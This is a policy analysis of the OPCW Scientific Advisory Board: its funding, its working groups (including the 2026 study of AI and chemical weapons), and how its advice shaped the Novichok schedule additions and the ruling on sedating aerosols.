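Money limits the board more than most of these rules do. The OPCW's regular budget pays for travel and living costs at one meeting a year, and the decision that set up the board requires any other meeting to be "at no cost to the OPCW". Working groups and workshops therefore depend on donors. The European Union and the United States funded the two groups at work in 2025. Mexico and the Philippines had recently given to the board's trust fund, as Russia had a few years earlier. Members must disclose every year who paid for them to attend working groups and extra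 meetings. Disclosure may discourage donors from trying to influence experts, but it doesn't provide money for subjects that no donor wants to fund.

### How a question becomes advice

The Director-General can put any relevant item on the board's agenda or ask for advice between sessions. The board can give advice quickly. On 2 May 2018, the Director-General asked governments for information about new types of nerve agent, according to the document list on the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page. The board completed its advice on the subject on 3 July, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023).

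The Secretariat may also ask the board for technical help, and the Council or the Conference may ask the Director-General to call a special meeting of the board. The board can raise a subject itself, because reporting on new science is part of its job. The terms of reference give a single government no such right, so it would have to persuade the Director-General or enough other governments that its question was worth asking.

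When a question needs more work than the board can do in a week, the Director-General may set up a temporary working group after consulting the board, without approval from the Council or the Conference. The board's chair picks a board member to lead the group, subject to the Director-General's agreement, and the Director-General sets the question and the deadline. Outside experts can join, and board members may suggest people who are not on any government's list. Hotchkiss and Clapham's *Temporary working groups of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* describes five groups that worked between 2011 and 2023 on the convergence of chemistry and biology, education, verification, investigative methods and the analysis of toxins.

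The next group, on chemical forensics, illustrates the process. An inspector who finds sarin in a soil sample also wants to know who made it. The impurities in the sample can give clues, because different recipes leave different traces. At the 2025 session, a chemist from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, told the board how her team had made fentanyl in several ways, exposed it to liver enzymes to imitate what happens in the body, and used the impurities to tell the recipes apart.

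The group on investigative methods had called for better forensic skills in 2019. In February 2023 the board wrote that chemical profiling, the study of a chemical's impurities, needed an in-depth review, and suggested that the Director-General might set up a group. The Director-General, then Fernando Arias, acknowledged a "growing call" for stronger forensics but promised nothing. A new group started work on 1 January 2024 with a two-year mandate. According to Hotchkiss and Clapham, it had 17 members from 15 countries, ten of them from outside the board.

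By April 2025 the group had held four of its six planned meetings, and its chair, Anne Bossée of the French defence laboratory DGA, told the full board about several obstacles. Chemists had too little reference data to compare samples with. Security restrictions stopped some laboratories that work for the OPCW from using online AI tools, and many analysts had little experience with such tools. Board members asked how well the results would stand up in court.

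Meanwhile, the OPCW's own laboratory was working on the same problem. From 2015 to 2023 it offered outside laboratories an optional forensic exercise as part of their regular tests, but participation fell from 2020 until the exercise was no longer worth running. In 2025 the OPCW laboratory was planning a new exercise, Icarus, in which laboratories would match samples under realistic conditions.

Bossée's group aimed to finish its report by the end of 2025. Under the rules, the board reviews a working group's report and sends comments to the Director-General, but it must attach the original "without modification" to its own annual report. This safeguard lets governments read what the specialists wrote before anyone has softened it.

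The board also makes recommendations of its own. At the end of its four-day session in April 2025, it asked the Director-General to consider workshops on seven topics, including cheap sensors, hospital preparedness, the destruction of small amounts of warfare agents and the diagnosis of toxin poisoning. It suggested another workshop on portable equipment for inspectors and wanted the Secretariat to hire more people who understood emerging technologies.

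Arias responded on 10 June in a note to the Executive Council, *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (OPCW, 2025). He supported the workshop topics in general and called three particularly useful: sensors, medical preparedness and chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Those three did not include the two topics closest to the treaty's lists of chemicals, which only governments can change. One was the nerve agents that states added to the schedules in 2019, and the other was meant to give "a scientific underpinning" to discussions about adapting the Annex on Chemicals. He welcomed the recommendation on staff but did not commit to any new posts.

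Arias also asked the board to cover the possible misuse of pesticides in its next report for a Review Conference, with particular attention to the drones and sprayers that farmers use to spread them. An Algerian chemist had spoken at the session about pesticides, many of which are toxic to people as well as pests.

The Council met four weeks later, from 8 to 11 July. It may discuss a note like this one or refer a matter to the Conference, and it can decide matters of substance itself if 28 of its 41 members agree. The Conference can take decisions and issue guidelines to both the Council and the Secretariat. But Article VIII does not require either body to respond to the board's recommendations. The Director-General can usually act alone on recommendations about the Secretariat's routine work, such as testing a new detector, but those that need a change to the schedules or a larger budget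 require governments to act.

### A proposal that shrank

The board's proposal for a working group on drugs that act on the central nervous system was less successful than its proposal for one on forensics. These drugs, of which fentanyl is the best known, are the main concern under the law enforcement exception. In December 2021 the Conference asked the board to keep reviewing the science. In February 2023 the board recommended the working group on these drugs in the same report that suggested the forensics group. It would include other international bodies, such as the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs.

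In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), Arias agreed that the board should "remain vigilant" about the subject but did not mention the proposed group. The forensics group began ten months later. The board's 2024 session report still listed a group on nervous-system drugs only as a topic for future consideration (OPCW, 2024). By 2025 the board had asked for a workshop instead, and Arias agreed.

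The proposal may have shrunk for practical reasons. Two groups, one on forensics and one on AI, were already running on donated money in 2025, and the Secretariat has limited staff to support them. But politics may also have played a part. Better forensics helps inspectors with work they already do, whereas a thorough study of incapacitating drugs might find that none is safe to use on a crowd, which would be awkward for any government that wanted to keep that option open. A Director-General who has to work with governments on both sides has a reason to prefer a workshop. It is unclear from the documents whether this was why the proposal shrank.

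### The report to the Review Conference

The board's largest product is the scientific report it prepares for each Review Conference. For the 2018 report, the board held 27 meetings and workshops and published 33 reports, according to the OPCW's *Science Advice, Science Diplomacy and Science Communication*. The 2023 report drew on 19 reports and on 21 meetings and workshops, attended by 546 people from 50 States Parties. Members also used scientific papers, patents and their own expertise. The number of meetings and reports fell at least partly because the pandemic kept members from meeting in person for three years.

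The 2023 report has 45 paragraphs of recommendations under seven headings. The main ones were:

- Governments should share what they know about the nerve agents added to the schedules in 2019, including how to detect them, how they break down and how to treat victims.
- The OPCW should watch how quickly AI allows chemists to find new poisons and ways to make them, and should also use AI to improve its own inspections.
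- It should work with laboratories that can identify more toxins than ricin and saxitoxin. Toxins vary so much in size and chemistry that no single method detects them all.
- It should look for better ways to prove exposure to chlorine gas, and to distinguish it from exposure to other reactive forms of chlorine.
- It should monitor farm drones and new methods of drug delivery, either of which could help someone to spread a poison.
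- It should gather information about chemical munitions dumped at sea, because the destruction of declared stockpiles was nearly complete.

None of the 45 paragraphs contained a proposal to change the schedules or the definition of a chemical weapon. Most were requests for the Secretariat to monitor, evaluate or organise something. Such recommendations are easy to accept, but it is hard to tell later whether anyone carried them out, since "continue to evaluate" has no end point.

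The board was more pointed in its request for information about the 2019 nerve agents, complaining that the lack of data was hampering inspections, protection and the work of the laboratories. The Secretariat did not have all the information it needed to keep its own inspectors safe. Some governments presumably know more than they have published, and they have an obvious reason for secrecy, since details that help doctors treat victims may also help someone planning an attack. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, the board asked for a workshop on these chemicals. By the third request, it could report that the scientific literature had grown.

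The board also left citations to the scientific literature out of the report "for clarity" and offered States Parties a fully referenced version on request. This probably makes the report easier for diplomats to read, but outside chemists can't readily check its claims.

Arias's response and the report were both dated 22 February 2023, so governments had them about 12 weeks before the conference opened. He endorsed the recommendations as a whole, but he more often "noted" or "recognised" individual ones than said what he would do about them. On AI, he gave much of the task back to the board, asking it to follow developments "with renewed interest" and to identify opportunities for the Secretariat.

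The board has begun preparing its report for the next Review Conference. In 2025 its secretary, a member of the OPCW's staff, recommended that the report be ready by early autumn 2027. Members had already started to debate which subjects had changed enough since 2023 to include.

### Why the board advises the Director-General

Because the board answers to the Director-General rather than the Conference, no single government can block a question, a working group or a finding. The Review Conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document, but the Director-General could still set up the forensics group the board had suggested. If the board answered to the Conference, governments would have to agree on each question before the scientists could begin, and a government that feared the answer could at least delay it. Governments would probably also want to negotiate the wording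 of the reports.

The arrangement also brings the advice to the people who can use most of it. Many of the board's recommendations concern detectors, laboratory methods and training, which the Secretariat handles. Smallwood concluded that experts' influence depends partly on support from the institution around them, and the Director-General has good reason to support a board that improves the OPCW's own work.

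The main drawback is that the board depends heavily on the Director-General, who appoints its members, may add to their agenda, decides which working groups will exist and can dismiss a member. Under Article VIII, the Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation, for a four-year term that it may renew once. The article also forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government, but one who hopes for a second term may not want to press a subject that divides the Council. A Director-General with little interest in science could let the board do little more than hold its annual meeting without breaking any rule.

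Publication is a partial remedy because governments receive both the board's report and the Director-General's response, and can see which recommendations are not addressed in the response. Some of the board's contact with governments is also more direct than the formal rules suggest. Its chair speaks at the annual Conference, and its members brief diplomats.

Publication does less to make governments respond. The board addresses its advice to the Director-General, so a government can ignore a recommendation without rejecting it or explaining why. A Director-General can organise a workshop on the 2019 nerve agents but can't make anyone bring data to it. One possible improvement would be to require the Council to reply to each recommendation that needs action by governments, even if only to reject it. That would put governments' reasons on record without letting them choose the board's questions.

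## How the Scientific Advisory Board studied artificial intelligence

In March 2026 a temporary working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board published a 120-page report on what AI means for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is the only completed study of AI by a weapons treaty's science body. The group found that software and robots are taking over parts of a chemist's work, which could make a weapons programme easier to run and harder to notice. The group also gave much of its attention to how the OPCW could use AI itself.

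### The run-up and the Rabat conference

Board members discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and held a workshop on its uses in chemistry in June 2022, according to the working group's report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April 2024 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, called ten outside experts to The Hague for two days. IBM, Google DeepMind and the consulting firm Accenture took part, according to AiXist (2025), a civil society consortium on AI and existential risks. At its next session the board recommended creating a working group, according to the OPCW (2025), and in July Arias told the Executive Council that he would create one.

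That October, Morocco and the OPCW held a three-day conference in Rabat on AI and the convention. It drew 190 people from 46 States Parties, including officials, academics and people from the chemical industry. According to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), they discussed the risks of AI and how to make sure its benefits reached every region. Many governments value the convention partly for the help it offers with peaceful chemistry, so they would probably have been less receptive to a study that treated AI only as a threat.

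Meanwhile, the OPCW had launched an AI Research Challenge to find ways AI could improve its own work. Its evaluators chose four projects on forensics and identifying chemicals.

### Members and meetings

The working group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its terms of reference covered the state of the art and "expected near-term progress" in six technical areas. They also covered which warning signs might reveal misuse, which AI tools the OPCW could already adopt, and how AI might affect verification.

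Only three of the group's 15 members sat on the board. Eight worked at universities and two at military institutions. The rest included employees of Google DeepMind, Accenture, the synthesis-software company Chemical.AI and CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that supplies chemical data. This gave the group expertise that the board, which had many defence scientists, lacked. Some members also worked for organisations with a commercial interest in the software under study.

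Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture chaired the group, which split into four subgroups:

- Subgroup 1 studied the planning of chemical synthesis and automated laboratories.
- Subgroup 2 studied how to organise, protect and check data.
- Subgroup 3 studied software that predicts a chemical's properties, and ways of combining readings from different sensors.
- Subgroup 4 studied simulation and training.

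The full group met in The Hague in April and September, and in Shanghai in June at an AI centre run by China and the other BRICS countries. China hosted the Shanghai meeting and the United States helped pay for the group, so the leading rivals in AI both supported the study. All 15 members had to agree on the findings.

### Planning a synthesis and carrying it out

Retrosynthesis software works backwards from a target molecule to find a route for making it. In April 2025 Subgroup 1 called this "largely a solved problem", according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). Two months later it was more cautious, reporting that the free tools it had reviewed mostly led users to routes already in the scientific literature, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). New routes to complicated molecules needed better software, and an expert still had to judge whether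 the routes would work.

The speakers in April gave very different impressions of how far AI had come. Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind said that the best models beat experts on tests of graduate-level science. Matthew Gaunt, a Cambridge chemist and member of the group, thought that truly predictive models of chemistry were decades away. Both could be right, since answering an exam question is easier than predicting how a reaction will turn out. Stanisław Jastrzębski, whose company molecule.one sells planning software, estimated that 30% to 50% of reactions fail, and cited a failure rate of 35% for one common type. At that rate, a five-step route would work at the first attempt only about 12% of the time.

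Automation could help with those failures by making it easier to try again. The group distinguished two kinds of automated laboratory. A cloud laboratory takes instructions over the internet, and its robots do the experiment at the provider's site. A self-driving laboratory also has software that analyses each result and chooses the next experiment. The group cited a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering cloud laboratories.

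In September 2025 Subgroup 1 judged that making toxic chemicals still took substantial human expertise, "thereby limiting the immediate risk of misuse", according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). The group also heard evidence suggesting that automation could reduce the expertise needed. Jason Hein, a member from the University of British Columbia, described an automated reactor that had enabled a first-year undergraduate to carry out a complex synthesis, warning the student when, for example, an ingredient was going in too fast. On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American company, showed a system that can guide non-experts through making medicines step by step. Experts still had to design the process in both cases, but once they have, many people with much less skill may be able to repeat it.

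Making a nerve agent has always required tacit knowledge, which chemists gain by fixing experiments that go wrong. The group's main worry about expertise was that AI might make up for a novice's lack of this knowledge. In its final report, the group wrote that AI can now help with choosing routes, reagents and reaction conditions, and that AI agents can pursue a goal for long periods with little guidance. The group relied on published research and expert speakers, so it could not measure how much more a novice could achieve with AI. That would take controlled trials like those that researchers have run with novices in biology.

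### Fewer of the usual warning signs

Governments have traditionally looked for weapons programmes by watching who buys certain chemicals and equipment. Someone who designs a molecule with software and has a remote laboratory make it may buy neither. The OPCW group concluded that monitoring purchases "may provide only a partial picture" in such cases, and that more of the evidence would be in logins, searches and online orders.

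Some physical evidence would remain, because the laboratory must still buy the ingredients and ship the product. A cloud laboratory could be easier to police than a hidden workshop, since it keeps digital records and operates from a known site, but this depends on its owner checking who the customers are and what they order. Those checks would be no safeguard if the laboratory belonged to a government that wanted to hide its work.

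Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, told the OPCW group in April that new methods of synthesis might allow production in amounts too small for states to have to declare. This raised doubts about whether inspections based on the schedules could remain effective. Her staff had begun to explore choosing inspections more by risk, but governments disagreed on how to define risk. Almost a third of them had not yet passed the national laws the treaty requires, which was already causing serious under-reporting.

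### The 16 recommendations

The group sorted its recommendations into five categories. The table also separates those about threats to the treaty from those about the use of AI by the OPCW and its members.

| Category | Threats to the treaty | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 1. Keep following AI and its effects on the convention<br>2. Follow automated laboratories and learn to assess them | |
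| Outreach and engagement | 3. Strengthen ties with other organisations working on AI<br>4. Keep a list of synthesis-software vendors and contact them<br>5. Work with AI developers, chemists and journals<br>6. Draw up indicators of misuse | |
| Verification | | 7. Process states' declarations with AI<br>8. Look for other uses in verification<br>9. Test AI for detecting and identifying chemicals |
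| Organisational readiness and training | 14. Explore unlisted chemicals and new routes to known agents | 10. Hire AI specialists<br>11. Train staff with virtual and augmented reality<br>12. Simulate chemical plants and accidents<br>13. Build a secure chatbot |
| Capacity building | 15. Teach governments to recognise misuse | 15. Teach them to manage data and use AI safely<br>16. Pair states that are advanced in AI with others |

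Recommendation 1 is the most important, because the others will become outdated without it. The group suggested periodic reviews by OPCW staff, meetings of experts, small groups drawn from the board, or some combination of these. It did not say how often these should happen or who should be responsible. In June 2025, Subgroup 3 had proposed a firmer arrangement, a permanent AI unit under the board, but the final 16 recommendations do not include it. The terms of reference also allowed the board and the Director-General to extend the group.

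The vendor list in Recommendation 4 would emphasize software that anyone can use without proving who they are. The OPCW would tell the companies about the convention and encourage them to take precautions, such as checking users' identities, blocking requests for banned chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. It could not require these precautions because, as the group acknowledged, the OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI.

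For Recommendation 6, the group offered four possible indicators of misuse:

- getting or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason
- unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms
- sensitive queries through anonymous connections
- rapid development of new precursors

An honest drug company might well show the last of these, and perhaps the second, so the indicators would need a lot of context to be useful. A more basic problem is that software companies hold most of the records. A ministry official can't spot strange queries unless a company reports them, and the recommendation doesn't include a duty to report. If somebody runs an open-source program on their own computer, no company has a record either. The indicators would therefore work better on commercial services than on the freely available tools that worried the group most.

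Recommendation 14 was to use the attackers' methods for defence. The group wrote that thousands of chemical relatives of known warfare agents might be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The OPCW could use AI to look for the most dangerous ones, and for ways of making known agents from unmonitored ingredients. AI could also predict how a new agent would evaporate, how toxic it would be and what signature it would give on a detector, so that inspectors could prepare before anyone used it. The group thought this was particularly needed for the poorly documented nerve agents that states agreed in 2019 to add to the schedules from 2020.

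Such predictions can be accurate. The group cited a model that averaged 87% accuracy across nine toxicity tests, whereas repeated animal tests agreed with each other only 81% of the time. But that model judges a chemical by its similarity to chemicals already tested, so it might do worse on a poison unlike any of them. Subgroup 1 had also warned in June that programs for inventing molecules produce such large and vague sets of candidates that it is extremely hard to know which deserve attention. A reliable map of unlisted poisons would also be dangerous if it leaked. The recommendation does not cover how to keep such a map secret, although the group wrote at length about protecting the OPCW's other data.

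The proposals for the OPCW's own use of AI are less dramatic and easier to carry out. About 90 governments send it declarations, in six languages, ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third use non-standard formats, sometimes handwritten, which staff have to type in by hand. Under Recommendation 7, AI would turn all the declarations into a searchable database, and experts would check the results. Inspectors could then see more easily where one country's declared exports don't match another's declared imports. The group took much of this plan from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is developing similar tools for its nuclear inspectors on computers with no outside connection.

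### How quickly the evidence aged

The group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient", and its own schedule supports this. Iljazi briefed the group on the most advanced models 11 months before the report came out, and said then that meaningful advances were already arriving within weeks. The overview of chatbots that the group heard in Shanghai described those available in June 2025. Members kept up with developments by meeting online until November, and they drafted the report with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a better model than any that the group's speakers could have described in April. Anthropic released that model in late September 2025, after the group's last full meeting, and had released a stronger one before the report appeared.

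Some of the scientific literature was older still. The group's best-known example of misuse was the 2022 MegaSyn experiment, in which researchers used a drug-design program to look for poisons. None of this makes the findings wrong, and the general direction they describe has continued. The judgement most likely to become outdated is the one from September 2025 that the need for human expertise limits the immediate risk. The recommendations don't specify what evidence would show that this was no longer true.

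The group also chose to concentrate on developments directly relevant to the OPCW "rather than on speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This was reasonable because governments find it harder to dismiss a report about tools that already exist. But governments also take years to agree on new inspection rules. If laboratories that need no skilled chemist are a few years away, the OPCW would have to start preparing for them now. The group could have included that warning in a short section of scenarios with rough probabilities, clearly separate from the findings, without weakening the rest of the report.

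### Reception in 2026

The report appeared on the OPCW's website before the full board had approved it. On 10 March 2026 Arias told the Executive Council that the board still had to formally adopt the report and that he then had to endorse it, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). He called it relevant and up to date and wanted governments to use it as a basis for discussion, but he did not respond to individual recommendations. The board's next session was due on 5–8 May.

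Governments first responded to the report at the same Council meeting. The European Union (2026) welcomed it and wanted outside experts and civil society to stay involved in the OPCW's work on AI. India (2026) only took note of the recommendations and asked for States Parties to consult on how to put them into practice. It also stressed the treaty's promise of cooperation in peaceful science. Neither position rules out action, but India's would give governments more control over what happens next.

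Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Mousannif, who was the group's vice-chair, described the analysis as "policy-neutral" in an April 2026 presentation, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. They left political considerations to the Director-General and the States Parties. Most of the recommendations are for the OPCW's staff, who could start on a list of vendors or a workshop on indicators without a vote. But hiring AI specialists and buying secure computers would probably require more money from governments. Arias, who commissioned the study, has since left office, so his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, would have to ask for that money.

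## When scientific advice has changed the chemical weapons rules

Most of the AI group's recommendations were for the OPCW's own staff. Only governments can act on advice that would change what states may do or must declare, and the board has been giving them such advice since 1998. In 2019 governments added a group of nerve agents to the schedules, and in 2021 they decided that spraying people with sedating drugs does not count as law enforcement. Both decisions came after people had died, and a group of states wrote and campaigned for each proposal. The board's advice on riot control agents served as guidance without such a campaign. Its advice on chemicals made by living cells had produced no decision by 2019.

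### How governments change the schedules

The CWC itself is extremely hard to amend. Under its *Article XV*, a third of the members must agree to hold a conference on an amendment. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all members, with none against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

There is an easier route for "matters of an administrative or technical nature" in the treaty's annexes, and all changes to the schedules go this way:

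1. A State Party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it on to the Executive Council and all the other members.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the treaty and its implementation.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council recommends that states adopt or reject it.
4. States then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation takes effect, whether it was for or against.
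5. If any state objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
6. An approved change comes into force 180 days after the Director-General notifies states of it, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

A proposal is considered approved if no member objects, so it can become law in about a year without a vote by the full membership. A single objection can't block a proposal, because the Conference can still adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. But the Conference normally meets once a year, so an objection can cause a long delay.

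The Scientific Advisory Board has no formal part in this procedure. In 2019 several states, including Syria, suggested that the Board work out a compromise between two rival proposals. According to the OPCW (2019), Article XV did not allow this because only States Parties can make proposals.

### Novichok nerve agents

Novichok is the popular name for a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists reportedly developed during the cold war. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, published what he said were their structures in a 2008 book. The board discussed the agents in 2011 and again in its October 2012 report for the 2013 Review Conference. The board noted that the chemicals were supposedly very toxic, had no recorded industrial use and in some cases fell outside every schedule. But it could find no peer-reviewed research to confirm any of this, so it was "not in a position to make further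 comments".

Some outside observers had wanted the board to recommend changes to the schedules. According to a working paper in the OPCW records of the conference, the board recommended none and stressed that the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical already covered every possible agent. The board was right about the law, but peer review is a poor way to check claims about a secret weapon, because the people who know most about it do not publish.

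On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study for UNIDIR by a former OPCW official, describes how states responded. On 4 April Guatemala became the first to ask whether the incident might lead to a change in the schedules. Two weeks later Italy called the unlisted agents "a worrying challenge" to verification, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft some changes. None of the three made a formal proposal. By 2 May the Director-General had asked the board for advice and governments for information, according to the OPCW's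 *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018).

The board replied on 3 July, three days after a second poisoning with the same chemical, in nearby Amesbury, which killed one person. It had identified several families of chemicals that might include Novichoks and had found no lawful use for any of them. It recommended considering whether to change the schedules. It also wanted inspectors to have suitable detectors, protective equipment and medical treatment, but almost nobody had published the data needed to provide these. It therefore urged governments to share what they knew in ways that would not help anyone make the agents. Russia was the only state to publicly acknowledge responding to the Director-General's request. It sent papers and patents it had already cited when suggesting that Western countries might have invented Novichoks. Kelle found that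 these documents could not support that claim.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first formal proposal in October 2018, for two very broad families of chemicals. Each molecule in them has four places where a chemist can vary the structure, mostly by attaching carbon chains of up to ten atoms. There are 879 such chains, not counting rings. Two of the places can also hold a hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options for each. The other two are on the same nitrogen atom, so their order doesn't matter and there are 386,760 possible pairs. Together, these options give about 300 billion structures (880 × 880 × 386,760).

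A definition this broad is hard to evade with a small change to a molecule, but it probably also covers many chemicals that are not very dangerous. Russia made this criticism and also argued that two families might not be enough. Its own proposal had five groups. Two resembled the families in the joint proposal but allowed only chains of one or two carbon atoms, which reduced them to seven chemicals. The third was a single related chemical, and the fourth contained 14 chemicals of a type that Soviet chemists had described around 1970. The fifth contained two families that appeared in 1980s US Army patents and that nobody had linked to Novichoks.

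| Step | Proposal by the US, Canada and the Netherlands | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | Adopt, 14 January 2019 | Reject, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference decision | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Four of the five groups adopted, 27 November 2019 |
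| Entry into force | June 2020 | June 2020 |

The Council accepted the joint proposal by consensus, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision. The Council voted down the Russian package mainly because the OPCW's staff had found that the 14 chemicals did not meet the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia and Burundi then objected, and both proposals went to the Conference.

Russia later suggested changes to the disputed group. As the Conference opened, CBW Events (2019) reported that the United States and Britain had reacted positively. Russia then withdrew the 14 chemicals, and the Conference adopted everything else together by consensus. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force. The joint proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019 if nobody had objected, so the dispute delayed it by about eight months.

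The poisonings clearly mattered more than the advice. The board had known of the problem since 2011, but no state proposed a change until after Salisbury. In a press release quoted by China Daily, the OPCW linked the additions to the "recent use" of chemical weapons. The board also didn't write the new entries. The three governments behind the joint proposal seem to have known more than the board did, since their diplomats said that one of the proposed chemical families included the Salisbury agent. As examples, the governments named some of the bulkiest molecules in each family, which nobody had publicly linked to Novichoks. They may have wanted to avoid pointing to the most dangerous ones.

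Scientific work still affected the result. The staff's evaluation gave other governments a technical reason to refuse the 14 chemicals, and Russia eventually gave them up. The board had also called for reference data to help laboratories identify the new agents, and the Council approved such data for the OPCW's database in 2021 and 2022. The additions were easier to accept because they would cost industry almost nothing. The OPCW's staff had found no commercial uses for the chemicals and did not expect the change to affect declarations much.

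In August 2020, about two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW reported that the agent combined features of two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. One of those entries, proposed by Russia, covers only a single chemical. Kelle concluded that no list will ever be complete. The agent was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

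### Sedating drugs in the air

In October 2002, Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by releasing an aerosol (a fine airborne spray) of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. They freed hostages, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. This is the only known large-scale use of such chemicals. It showed how someone might use the CWC's exception for law enforcement to justify a lethal attack.

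In its 2012 report, the board considered the term "non-lethal" inappropriate for these drugs because the toxicity of any chemical depends on the dose. An anaesthetist can measure a dose for one patient and watch the patient's breathing, but a spray spreads unevenly through a crowd, and some people react more strongly than others. Police who want it to work quickly may also need to release a lot of it. A drug with a wide safety margin in hospital can therefore have a very narrow one when sprayed into a crowded theatre. The board added that companies usually publish toxicity data from small rodents, which can react very differently from other species to drugs such as fentanyl.

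It called its technical discussion "exhaustive" and said the discussion might resume if someone supplied information on specific drugs or ways of spreading them. It recommended that the OPCW prepare to investigate the use of such drugs, for example by developing methods of chemical analysis. Governments agreed on a rule nine years later.

In its report for the 2018 Review Conference, which the OPCW published that April, the board again warned of the "very low safety margin" of such sprays and noted that their use in law enforcement had caused deaths. At the Review Conference, one group of states submitted a joint paper on the subject and Russia submitted its own. The Council recommended a decision in March 2021, and the Conference adopted it on 1 December.

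In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the Conference decided that using these chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes", so a government can no longer defend such a spray as lawful policing. The Conference also noted that munitions specifically designed to harm people with these aerosols are chemical weapons. The decision does not cover the use of these drugs for other lawful purposes, such as medicine. Because it covers only aerosols, it also leaves open whether police could deliver such a drug another way, such as by dart.

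The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe as voting against. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that abstained. Iran made a statement on behalf of itself, China, Russia and Syria. Armenia spoke for the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance. The report doesn't record the opponents' arguments.

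The Conference adopted an "understanding" of the existing text, which needed only a two-thirds majority. Any one of the ten opponents could have blocked an amendment defining law enforcement. A reasonable objection is that states joined a treaty with a broad exception, and a majority has now narrowed it for everyone. The best reply is that the treaty already required the types and quantities of any chemical to suit its lawful purpose. A drug that nobody can spray over a crowd without a serious risk of killing some of the people in it is hard to reconcile with law enforcement.

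This reply depends on the board's findings, which the Conference cited at length in the preamble to its decision. Without them, the sponsors would have had to make the factual case themselves, and some of them had strong political motives. A U.S. government report called the decision a "U.S.-led effort" that was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes. The decision had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021), and the board gave them evidence from outside any one government. But the board had made much the same argument in 2012, so the sponsors' campaign is a better explanation than the board's advice for why the decision came in 2021.

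The Conference noted that its understanding reflected the current state of science and asked the board to report on the subject at least once per Review Conference. A government could therefore try to reopen the question if someone developed a drug with a much wider safety margin. The government would have to show that the drug was safe when sprayed over a mixed crowd, which is much harder than showing that it is safe in a hospital.

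### Which chemicals count as riot control agents

The CWC defines a riot control agent as any chemical not listed in its schedules that rapidly causes irritation or other disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. Tear gas is the usual example. The treaty has no list of these agents, so two governments could classify the same product differently when they declare what they hold.

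The Director-General asked the board to resolve this. The board gave its first advice in May 2014 and more in March 2017, according to the OPCW's document list. It considered 60 chemicals, including some that companies sold for riot control and some that researchers had only studied, and concluded that 17 met the definition.

The board didn't need an attack or a proposal from a state to do this work. It also didn't need a vote, because the definition and the duty to declare were already in the treaty. The list gives governments a common reference when they fill in their declarations, but it is only advice, and they may disagree with it.

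The board's work on riot control agents became more important when the Conference turned to sedating drugs. The board included that work as an annex to its 2018 report and explained that drugs acting on the central nervous system do not meet the definition of a riot control agent. Tear gas briefly irritates the eyes and airways, while fentanyl acts mainly on the brain and can stop a person's breathing. In the 2021 decision, the Conference recognised the board's "extensive work" on riot control agents and used this distinction, so a government can't simply relabel a sedating spray as a kind of tear gas.

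### Chemicals made by living cells

The CWC requires states to declare plants that make unlisted organic chemicals if the chemicals are "produced by synthesis". The negotiators who chose this phrase may have been thinking of chemists mixing ingredients in a reactor. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a factory where yeast or engineered bacteria make the product.

In its 2012 report, the board wrote that "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance" should count. This makes scientific sense because a molecule is the same whether a cell or a machine made it. The board thought it unlikely that anyone would use biological methods to make the classic nerve and blister agents, but it expected these methods to make toxins and bioregulators easier to produce. An inspection system that ignored biological production would miss some of the factories best suited to making them.

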